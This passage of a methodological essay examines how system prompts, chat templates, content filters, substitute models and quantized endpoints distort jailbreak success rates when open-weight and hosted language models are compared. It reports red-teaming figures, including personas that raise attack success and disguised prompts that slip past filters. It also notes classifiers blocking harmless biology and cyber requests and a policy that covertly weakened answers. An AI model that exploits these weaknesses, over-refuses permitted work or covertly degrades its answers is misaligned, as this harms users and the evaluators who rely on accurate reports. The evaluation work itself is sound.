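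In 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality described in the system prompt raised the attack's success rate above the baseline. On Llama 2 7B, one attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. On Llama 3.1 8B, a different attack's rate fell from 54% to 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person. The same requests always failed without an attack, so the personalities alone did not remove the models' refusals.

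The team also tried 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online, on two sizes of Llama 2 and with one attack. A selection of the results from Park and colleagues shows what happened to the ranking:

| System prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 14% |
| Executive assistant | 10% | 38% |
| Resume editor | 40% | 20% |
| English tutor | 52% | 18% |
| Data analyst | 74% | 12% |

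The smaller model looked more robust at baseline but was less robust under 13 of the 15 role prompts. A tester who used only the baseline would have recommended the model that did worse in most of these ordinary roles.

It is less clear how far this generalises. The 2% success rate was one success in 50 requests, but the jump held up when the team ran 520 requests from the same source, with the rate rising from 1.5% to 53.9% under the conscientious prompt. But on two other lists of requests, Llama 2 7B stayed at 0% in all six states, while the 13B model ranged from 7% to 50% on one of them. The 2% also came from running the model without randomness, and at a temperature of 1 the baseline was 20%. These are old, small models, and nobody has published the same experiment on current ones behind an API.

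The wording of a personality description also affects the success rate. The team reworded each description ten times for Llama 2 13B without changing its meaning. The average success rate over the rewordings was 6 to 17 points higher than with the original description, although the order of the five personalities stayed the same. A ten-point gap between two models tested under one wording could therefore disappear under another.

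To summarise this instability, Park and colleagues propose an indicator for a model $m$ and an attack $a$,

$$\mathrm{SSI}(m,a) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{Std}_{s\in S}\big(\mathrm{ASR}(m,a,s)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, including the baseline, and a value of 1 means that the success rate never changes. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar baselines under one attack, 88% and 90%, but indicators of 0.881 and 0.621. The difference is real, but the indicator is easy to misread. Llama 3.1 gets its low value because every personality made it safer, and Vicuna 7B gets 0.977 because the attack nearly always works on it. The lowest and highest success rates would tell a buyer more.

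The choice of system prompt hardly matters for some attacks. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested its own attack on several frontier models, once with a system prompt from earlier research and once with an empty one. The attack's success rate stayed above 93% on GPT-5-Chat, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2 with either prompt. But an attack with a high success rate can still depend on the system prompt. The attack that worked on Llama 3.1 8B 90% of the time at baseline worked only 38% of the time under the extraverted description.

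Hiding a system prompt may not protect a service much either. Park and colleagues rebuilt one attack with the system prompt's personality already in place, and it did no better overall than the version built without it. In about 80% of cases, the search produced exactly the same text.

### Prompts written for safety

A system prompt written to block jailbreaks can affect an attack's success rate more than the difference between an open-weight model and a closed one. In *AutoRAN* (2025), a strict safety prompt cut the success rate from 100% to 20% on the open-weight Qwen3-8B, and from 96% to 8% on Claude 3.7. If the provider had added that prompt to Claude without telling the tester, who then ran Qwen without it, the success rates would have been 8% on Claude and 100% on Qwen, although the two models are only four points apart when neither has the prompt.

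This is close to the best case for such a defence, because the prompt's writers knew exactly how the attack worked. The prompt also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 10.8% to 25.3% on Qwen and from 9.6% to 22.1% on Claude.

In 2023, Meta dropped the original system prompt for its Llama 2 chat models, which stressed safety, because it caused too many false refusals. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, measured the prompt's effect on the 7B model. With GPT-4 as the judge, attacks succeeded 92% of the time with no system prompt and 51% with the original one. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rates were 95% and 74%. Two testers of the same Llama 2 model could therefore have reported success rates up to 41 points apart because only one of them used the prompt.

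Safety prompts may also become less effective as a conversation gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that, on short inputs, a safety system prompt worked about as well against fixed jailbreaks as the paper's more elaborate defences. It suggests that this is because the instructions are close to the attack, and that this advantage should shrink as more text separates the two. If that is right, single-message tests will overstate how well a service that relies on a hidden safety prompt resists jailbreaks in long conversations.

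### Chat templates

Developers train a chat model on conversations in one format, so a tester who uses the wrong format is testing the model outside the conditions of its safety training. *ChatBug* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit this by departing from the expected format, which a tester can also do by accident.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small comparison of two open-weight models, using complete harmful questions with and without the template. Adding the template lowered the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully from 32.9% to 16.7%, but raised it from 24.3% to 42.4% for Qwen3 4B. Which model looks safer therefore depends on whether the tester includes the template. The figures with the template are the better choice for most purposes because developers intend people to run the models that way, though an attacker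 who has the weights can leave it out.

Removing a template can also break a model, which makes the template's effect hard to measure. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 640 prompts on Gemma 4 31B with and without the template. Without it, about 77% of the answers to attack prompts were degenerate, mostly repeated text. The attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 19.7% according to one judge, largely because it rated the repetition as unsafe, but fell from 25.6% to 13.4% according to another. A simple search for refusal phrases produced an apparent effect of 52.5 points, since broken text contains no refusals. None of these numbers measures robustness. The Llama and Qwen comparison is less affected because its judge also checked whether answers were coherent, and because human raters found 24.8% of Llama's answers without the template harmful, not far from the judge's 32.9%.

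Even a tester who holds the weights may not see the whole template. Most model files include a template, but Gemma 4 31B gets its template from Ollama, the program that Gu and colleagues used to run it. They compared input lengths and found that Ollama added 15 or 16 tokens (word fragments), about seven more than the documented markers would need. The measured effect of their attack on Gemma also differed by almost 42 points between their two main runs, which used different versions of Ollama. The templates in the two versions were identical, so they don't explain the difference, and its cause is still unknown.

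The template is harder to check when a model is hosted. Gu and colleagues ran ten of their eleven models locally and one, Llama 4 Scout, through a hosting company. The company assembled the template and they had no record of it, so they do not treat the attack success rate for Scout as directly comparable with the others. They recommend publishing the name and version of the program that serves each model, and treating a hosted template as unknown. *EvalSafetyGap* also asks for the exact template, although it notes that the evidence on formatting comes mainly from tests of ability, where small format changes moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

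### Choosing a system prompt for the comparison

Testers have tended to use no system prompt for any model, the same prompt for every model, or each developer's recommended prompt.

Using no system prompt is the easiest policy to reproduce, and it keeps the tester's own text out of the result. Helm and colleagues used this policy for the 82 models in their study. It does not exclude text added by the provider, so comparisons that include hosted models are less controlled than they seem. It can also be unrepresentative, because most products give the model some instructions. For Llama 2 7B, the baseline of 2% was lower than the result under any of the five personalities or 15 roles.

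Even when every model gets the same prompt, models respond to it differently. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) added one safety prompt to 13 models that were using outside tools and facing attacks through them. The results ranged from an 8.98% improvement for o4-mini to a 5.30% worsening for Kimi K2. Seven of the nine proprietary models improved, and all four open-weight models got worse. If the six models that got worse had been a random selection, they would have included all four open-weight models only about 2% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but many of the changes were small, and patterns among 13 models are easy to find after the fact. Even so, a tester who gave every model this prompt would have unintentionally widened the gap between open and closed models.

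Some models also have no place for a system prompt. For Mistral 7B, *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) put the safety instructions at the start of the user's message instead. The same study gave Llama 3.1 the safety prompt from Llama 2. Both are reasonable workarounds, but the first gives the instructions a different status than they have in other models, and the second tests a newer model with a prompt written for an older one.

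Using each developer's recommended system prompt comes closest to testing the models as their makers intended, but the recommendations differ widely. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) used a default prompt for each model. Vicuna's describes a helpful and polite assistant, while Llama 2's tells the model not to produce harmful, unethical or illegal content. Part of any gap between the two models will come from this difference in prompts. When a developer recommends nothing, the tester has to improvise. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) took the safety prompt from the model card where there was one and wrote their own where there wasn't. They also ran each model without the safety prompt, so readers can see what it contributed. A developer could also exploit a rule of following recommendations by recommending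 a strict prompt that most customers would delete because it makes the model refuse too much.

To compare weights alone, it is probably best to test every model with the same system prompts, an empty one and a handful of ordinary ones that do not mention safety, and to report both the average and the range. If a model is hosted, the tester should add that its provider may have inserted text, because no choice of $u$ can rule this out.

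An as-deployed comparison should use whatever system prompt the product has. In a consumer app, the tester leaves the hidden prompt in place. A business that plans to build a tutoring service on an API should test with its own tutoring prompt, since results from an empty prompt may not carry over to the service.

In a full-access comparison, the attacker writes the system prompt, so the tester should look for one that makes the attack work better and count that search toward the attacker's effort. For Llama 2 7B, the search would have been short, because all 15 borrowed role prompts raised the success rate.

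## Filters, blocked requests and substitute models

Unlike a system prompt, which changes what the model writes, a filter can stop the caller from seeing the output. Besides input and output filters, some hosted services monitor the model while it works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning monitor checks that text for signs that the model has started to help with something harmful. Other monitors, such as Anthropic's probes, read the model's internal signals. Timm and colleagues recommend combining these layers so that one can catch what another misses.

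Anyone who builds on an API can add their own input and output filters. Reading the model's internal signals requires control of the machine that runs it, so a company hosting an open-weight model can do this but a customer of a closed service can't.

### What the caller sees

Providers differ in whether their filters are on by default. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters on the Gemini API, including one for jailbreak prompts, and all five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Microsoft filters prompts and answers at medium severity by default, according to its *Configure content filters*. A tester who uses default settings for both is therefore comparing one service with its adjustable filters off and another with them on.

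Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that customers cannot disable, even by turning off all five filters. Many jailbreak test requests fall in those areas. The same threshold can also block different content on the Gemini API and Google Cloud. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, while the default method described in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* is also based on how severe the harm would be.

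A block looks different from one service to the next. The table combines Google's documentation with Microsoft's and with Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

| What happened | What the caller receives |
|---|---|
| The Gemini API blocked a prompt or an answer | An error (HTTP 400) with a reason code and no text |
| Google Cloud blocked an answer from Gemini | A normal response with the stop code SAFETY and no text |
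| Microsoft blocked a prompt | An error (HTTP 400) |
| Microsoft blocked an answer | A normal response with the stop code content_filter and missing or incomplete text |
| Anthropic's API blocked a request | A normal response with the stop code refusal, usually a policy category, and missing or incomplete text |
| Anthropic passed the request to another model | An answer, with the name of the model that wrote it |
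| The model itself refused | Ordinary text that declines the request |

Careless scoring of blocked requests can greatly distort the attack success rate. Suppose a tester sends 100 disguised requests to a service. The model gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 30 requests in words, and the filters block the other 60. If the tester counts blocks as failed attacks, the attack success rate is 10%. If the tester's program drops blocks as technical errors, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If the judge only searches for refusal phrases, it will find none in the empty answers and may count all 60 blocks as successes, for a rate of 70%. Only the 10% rate is right for comparing systems as deployed, and none of the three measures how the model would respond without its filters.

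Testing software can hide the fact that a request was blocked. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing tool Inspect, says that a blocked request typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure at the task. This understates the model's ability in a capability test and overstates the quality of its safety training in a jailbreak test. Inspect keeps the stop code, so testers can separate out the blocked requests afterwards, and it can also be set to raise an error whenever a block occurs.

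When a block cuts an answer short, a jailbreak tester should send the text that arrived before it to the judge, because an attacker would already have read any dangerous content in it. Anthropic advises developers to discard such text, but that advice suits ordinary applications, not jailbreak tests.

If a provider suspends a tester's account halfway through a run, the remaining requests are missing data, and counting them as refusals would make the service look safer without evidence. A provider's terms can also deter testers from starting. Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on the model. A team with unpublished jailbreaks may well have the same concern.

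### Substitute models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The share will be far higher in a jailbreak test, which takes most of its requests from the areas the classifiers cover. Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The outcome also depended on whether the tester used Anthropic's own apps, which switched to Opus automatically, or the API, which returned a refusal unless the tester had asked for a substitute.

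Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with answers from substitute models included and once with blocked questions counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%, respectively. On the company's overall index, they were 75.14% and 74.92%, presumably because few of those tasks triggered a classifier. The scoring method can therefore greatly change results in one sensitive field even if it hardly affects a general benchmark.

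In a jailbreak test, a substitute model can raise or lower the requested model's score. When Opus answers a request sent to Fable, a tester who reads only the requested model's name will blame Fable for Opus's harmful answers and credit it for refusals that come from Opus's training. An as-deployed comparison should count the substitute's answer, since a user would receive it, but a weights-only comparison should leave it out because another model wrote it.

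This confusion has already contributed to a public dispute. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim about which model produced the outputs can be checked, because each API response identifies the model that answered.

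Even careful testers can miss a substitution. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. On the API, if a tester has enabled substitutes and one answers a request, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, without the marker that normally shows a handoff. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the tester may then be attacking Opus from the second turn on. If the classifier interrupts an answer that is being streamed (sent as the model writes it), the substitute continues from the partial text, so the judge may receive one answer written by two models.

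A service can also degrade an answer without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes one such policy, set out in Fable 5's system card, to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic apologised within days of the launch and made the intervention visible. The policy covered competitors' research, not the usual subjects of jailbreak tests. But a similar hidden safeguard on weapons questions would be very hard to detect from outside, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like one from a model that doesn't know the subject.

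### How much filters stop

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, a study published at the 2026 ACL conference on language processing, measured how much filters add to jailbreak robustness. The researchers gathered 417 harmful requests from existing lists and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran eight or nine attacks on each of five small open-weight models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

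They then ran the attack prompts and the answers through six filters. Four were dedicated classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard. The fifth, GradSafe, examines how a model's parameters would respond to a prompt, so it works only on inputs. The sixth was o3, a general-purpose reasoning model used as a detector.

The results for one attack on GPT-4o depend heavily on the filter. The attack disguises the request as a programming task and succeeded 71% of the time without an added filter. The false-alarm column comes from a separate test with plain, harmless requests.

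| Filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Passed both checks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 0% | – | 100% | 12% |
| o3 | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

OpenAI's filter caught few of the disguised prompts but more than half of the answers, probably because the disguise hid the request better than the reply. Testing only the inputs would have made this filter look nearly useless. InjecGuard did very well in this test, but another attack on GPT-4o got past it 63% of the time, so a ranking of filters based on one attack may not hold for another.

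PromptGuard flagged all of these prompts, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its perfect detection rate is meaningless. This weakens one of the study's main findings, that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, because a filter that flags everything would make that true of any attack. The finding still holds mainly because of o3, which missed fewer than 5% of prompts in most cases. o3's false-alarm rate of 14% is fairly high, but the harmless requests were deliberately difficult, such as one about the history of bomb technology, so ordinary users would trigger the filter less often.

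Getting past both checks is also different from a successful jailbreak. The pass rate includes attempts where the model refused and the filters saw nothing to flag. One attack on Qwen2.5 7B never produced a harmful answer, but 27% of the attempts still passed OpenAI's filter. Let $a$ be the success rate without a filter and $p$ the pass rate, both measured on the same attempts. The share $s$ that succeeds and also passes must satisfy

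$$\max(0,\;a+p-1)\;\le\;s\;\le\;\min(a,\;p).$$

For the programming disguise on GPT-4o with OpenAI's filter, $a$ is 71% and $p$ is 41%, so the true success rate through the whole system is between 12% and 41%. With Llama Guard, that rate is at most 13%.

These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. Most of the attacks were designed to beat the model's training and did not account for filters, and the researchers had a limited budget for queries. Someone who could see each block would change the prompt and try again.

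### Separating training from filters

The same study has enough data for a small example of a fair comparison, which needs results for each model with and without the same filter. The figures below are for one automated attack that refines its prompts against each model. The ranges come from the inequality above.

| Model | No filter | With Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 6–8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 0–14% |

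Llama 2 is much more robust than Mistral when neither model has a filter, but when both have one, their ranges overlap and either could be ahead. A tester who compared a filtered Mistral with an unfiltered Llama 2 would conclude that Mistral was safer by more than 20 points, even though its training left it far less resistant to the attack.

This is a two-by-two design. Write $p_{O,0}$ and $p_{O,1}$ for the success rates on an open-weight model without and with a filter, and $p_{A,0}$ and $p_{A,1}$ for those on an API-served model. Most published comparisons set a bare open-weight model against a filtered service. That difference can be split into two parts:

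$$p_{O,0}-p_{A,1}=(p_{O,0}-p_{A,0})+(p_{A,0}-p_{A,1}).$$

The first bracket is the gap in training, and the second is the effect of the service's filters. Both contain $p_{A,0}$, the unfiltered score of the API-served model, which an outside tester usually cannot measure.

Blocked requests cannot supply this number. If an input filter stops the request, the model never writes an answer. If an output filter stops the answer, the provider has the text but the tester doesn't. With $B$ as the share of requests blocked, all the tester knows is that

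$$p_{A,1}\;\le\;p_{A,0}\;\le\;p_{A,1}+B,$$

because every blocked request might have produced a harmful answer, or none of them might have. In the earlier example, with 10 harmful answers and 60 blocks out of 100, the unfiltered rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. An open-weight model that scores 50% without filters could have better or worse training than that. The 25% that comes from dropping the blocks isn't a good estimate either. It assumes that blocked requests resemble the rest, when the filter probably picked them out because they looked more dangerous. If a service disguises its blocks as ordinary refusals, the tester doesn't know $B$ and can't set even this upper limit.

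The reduction in success rate that a filter achieves on one model may not carry over to another. In the ACL study, the two Llama models resisted most attacks, but the prompts and answers in the attacks that succeeded tended to be harder for filters to detect. Filters may therefore help least on the attacks that get past good training.

Measuring an API-served model without its filters requires the provider's help. CAISI obtained versions of American models with the outer safeguards disabled. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, to a small group of approved users. A neater method is to record the filter's decisions without enforcing them, because one run then gives both the filtered and unfiltered scores. Google Cloud has a setting that does this for its adjustable filters, but only some customers can use it on released models.

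Anyone can put a filter around a downloaded open-weight model, but it is hard to choose one comparable to the closed provider's own, which is usually not for sale. A tester could take a public filter and adjust its threshold until the open-weight model turns away the same share of harmless requests as the closed service. Any remaining difference in attack success would then show which system gives more protection for the same rate of wrongly blocked requests. If no public filter does as well as the provider's, the closed service has a real advantage, which an as-deployed result should include.

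### Results before and after mitigations

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from FAR.AI, calls for a related pair of measurements, one before mitigations are applied and one after. Mitigations here include both refusal training and filters. The pre-mitigation model refuses nothing and ideally shows everything it can do, while the post-mitigation model is usually the one the public gets.

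They argue that neither measurement is enough alone. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company may be able to offer it safely through an API but should not release the weights. If a model has no dangerous abilities and doesn't refuse reliably, it may be safe to release today, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger one.

Their pair doesn't fill the gap in the two-by-two design, because the pre-mitigation model lacks both refusal training and filters. A full account of a closed model therefore needs three measurements: its abilities without refusals, its resistance to jailbreaks with refusal training alone, and its resistance with filters added.

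When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 report was the best example of publishing results from both before and after mitigations. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they still refused, and Google had reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Outside evaluators mostly tested finished products, probably because they had no access to anything else.

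FAR.AI had no such access either. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, its researchers instead estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to get past the filters, then rewrote those questions as realistic dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right. Judged on compliance alone, o1 and Gemini would look equally safe, but a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more. The method requires few resources and could be used on both open and closed models. However, it measures knowledge of chemistry and provides little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

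### Whether filters should count

The argument for counting filters is that they are part of the product. A person who wants to misuse Fable 5 has to get past its classifiers, and Anthropic says its strongest protections against the most dangerous uses are in those classifiers, not in the model's refusals. In its reply about the screenshots, the company said that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their own refusals. If that is right, a test that removes the filters removes the defence Anthropic relies on most and measures only the weaker defences that remain.

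The case against counting filters is that they can hide weak training, and that a company hosting an open-weight model can add them too. The ACL study supports this, since Llama Guard cut the attack success rate on Mistral 7B from 98% to at most 8% and took about 0.03 seconds per example. Comparing an unfiltered open-weight model with a filtered service gives the closed developer credit for a layer that a competitor could quickly add. Training also still matters when the filter fails, or when a customer uses the same model through a host that filters less.

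Stating which comparison is being made settles most of this disagreement, but not how to treat open-weight models. Although any host can add a filter, that doesn't affect an attacker who runs the model at home. The best evidence for an open-weight model is probably a pair of results, one for the bare weights, which applies to attackers who download the model, and one for a named host with its filters on, which applies to attackers who use that host.

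### Over-refusal

A service that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without some measure of over-refusal. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests by training its classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, which means a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The cyber classifiers may sometimes block uses they are meant to allow, such as debugging and reading security logs. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

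Anthropic says that one outside partner tested Fable 5 with single-message harmful cyber requests, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of them. Some of this impressive result may come from a classifier that blocks requests on much of the subject. The result would be more useful alongside the share of harmless cyber requests that the same system rejected.

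A tester can measure this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, as the ACL study did, and sending both to every system. It helps to record refusals, blocks and substitute answers separately. A student whose cell biology question goes to Opus loses less than one who gets an error, but still doesn't get the stronger model they asked for, so counting the substitution as either a refusal or a normal answer would be misleading. The tester should also send the harmless requests to the bare open-weight model, because refusal training causes false alarms of its own.

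The balance can change quickly. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology-related substitutions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker substitute, which by then was Opus 5. A biology score from June therefore describes a different product from the one sold under the same name in September. Google Cloud, by contrast, says it doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version after release, which makes results for its models easier to reproduce. For Fable 5, a tester would need to rerun both the harmful and the harmless requests after each change, since a looser classifier could let more of both through.

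## Which model was tested: versions, hosts and numerical precision

The retrained biology classifier changed how Fable 5 responded, but the model's name stayed the same. A provider can also replace the model itself without changing the name. Hosted models usually have two kinds of name. A dated identifier such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514 refers to one version, which should stay the same until the provider retires it. An alias refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers, so two testers who use the same alias a month apart may be testing different models.

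Downloaded weights don't change, but hosting companies run them with different software and at different numerical precisions. A name like "ChatGPT-5" or "Llama 3.1 70B" is therefore not enough to identify what somebody tested.

### Hosted models that change under one name

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that the provider could point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They weren't testing jailbreaks, so we can't tell how much an attack success rate would have changed. Kaplan also notes that such studies don't report the smallest change they could reliably detect. Some variation is normal even without an update. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found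 that repeated runs of the same version of a GPT model disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

A dated identifier reduces this risk, but infrastructure bugs and system prompt changes can still alter a model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three incidents that same year, altered system prompts for the chatbot Grok went live on X because of rogue employees or bad updates. Suppose a working server gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks and a faulty one to 60%, and 16% of a tester's requests reach the faulty one. The measured rate will be 26.4%, which is wrong for both servers.

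A tester's settings can also hide a change in the model. Kaplan retrained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers, on partly harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but when it reasoned first, its answers looked like those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, and a provider's routine update may have different effects, but the result is still a good reason to retest an updated model with reasoning both on and off.

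### One file, many endpoints

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a benchmark of hosted models, defines an endpoint by its provider, model, product tier, precision, decoding method and region. It compares 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b alone. Some hosts sell both a standard version and a "Turbo" or "Fast" version of the same model.

These products often differ in numerical precision. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, and quantization stores them in fewer bits. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its original size. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, so a host has a financial reason to quantize whether or not it tells customers.

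Testers who use a routing service may not know which host answered. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, recorded its reference answers through OpenRouter with the host fixed and rerouting switched off. A jailbreak tester who uses OpenRouter, as Helm and colleagues did for 82 models, needs the same two settings. Without them, one model's score may be an average over several hosts.

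Some quantized files in public registries do not work (*Broken on Arrival*, 2026). Garbled answers can make an attack success rate meaningless, as they did when Gemma ran without its chat template. Testers should therefore try some harmless questions before running the attacks.

### Comparing an endpoint with the original weights

A tester who has the original weights can check whether a host is serving the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this with a statistical test of whether two collections of text come from the same distribution. In their main experiment, they prompted for continuations of up to 50 tokens to 25 short Wikipedia passages. They collected an average of ten continuations per passage from the reference weights and ten from an altered copy that stood in for the endpoint, with the same settings for both.

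Two answers from the same model will usually differ, so the test compares how similar answers are within each source with how similar they are across the two. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the reference, and let $Q$ be the one from the endpoint. The distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

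$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint, but an answer from the reference matches an answer from the endpoint at only 9. The distance is then $12+12-2\times 9=6$. For identical sources, it would be zero apart from sampling noise. To measure that noise, the researchers drew both sets of answers from the reference weights and calculated the distance 1,000 times. They counted an endpoint as different if its distance exceeded 95% of those values.

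The test's developers tried it on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. In the median case, it detected the change 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

A summer 2024 audit covered 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts. An endpoint failed if its output differed from that of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 failed. The output of one host's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two hosts had disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. The results are out of date because both the hosts and the models have changed, but they show that undisclosed differences were common.

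A host can pass the test even if it has modified the file. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of the two hosts that had disclosed a change, in its case quantization. (Liang co-founded Together, but according to the paper, no audited company saw the results before publication.) A failed test also doesn't show that an endpoint is less safe, because the audit did not measure refusals, and even on a coding task the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

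A hidden system prompt can also make an endpoint fail a test of which model it serves. *AgentProv* (2026) found that prompts added by hosts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest hosts as having substituted another model. It instead compares the model's choices of software tools, on which the added prompts have little effect. This method suits a weights-only comparison. In an as-deployed comparison, it is useful for a text-based test to flag a hidden prompt, because the prompt may also change the attack success rate.

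### Ranks and fidelity scores

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor draws 100 answers to the same prompt from the reference weights, scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stood, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts about ten answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. A standard statistical test then measures how far the ranks depart from that even spread. The prompts come from real conversations, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise an audit and switch to the genuine model.

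The team simulated hosts that altered anywhere from none to all of their answers, and averaged the test's detection rate over that range. For hidden system prompts written to jailbreak the model, the average was between 0.85 and 0.90 on both models tested. For 4-bit copies of three models, it was between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit copies of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, it was 0.049, which is no better than chance because the test allows a 5% rate of false alarms, so the test would not detect a host switching either model to 8 bits. The hidden prompts were blatant, and a mild safety reminder would presumably be harder to detect.

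*Token Arena* gives each endpoint a fidelity score instead of a pass or a fail. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, then calculates

$$F = 100\left(1-\frac{D}{Z}\right),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between their token probabilities and $Z$ is a scaling constant. The benchmark labels an endpoint faithful at 99.5 or above, drifted from 95 up to 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95. Thirteen 16-bit endpoints for gpt-oss-120b averaged 99.7, and six 8-bit or "Turbo" endpoints averaged 92.1. The second group also scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another.

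The hosts had labelled those six products as 8-bit or faster versions, so the result shows that the score can detect quantization but doesn't show that these hosts were hiding it. The reference was an endpoint run by another host, Cerebras, so a score near 100 means agreement with Cerebras. It is unclear why 8-bit copies were detectable here when Zhu and colleagues could not detect two of theirs. The larger set of prompts may have helped, or the faster products may differ from the standard ones in more than precision.

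### Closed models without a trusted reference

All three methods need answers from a model the tester knows to be genuine. With a closed model, the tester can sample from $Q$ but has no trusted $P$ to compare it with. *Token Arena* calls fidelity "undefined by construction" for closed models that only their owner serves. If a cloud company also sells the model, a tester can compare that endpoint with the developer's own API, but this checks only the reseller, and the tester must still trust the developer.

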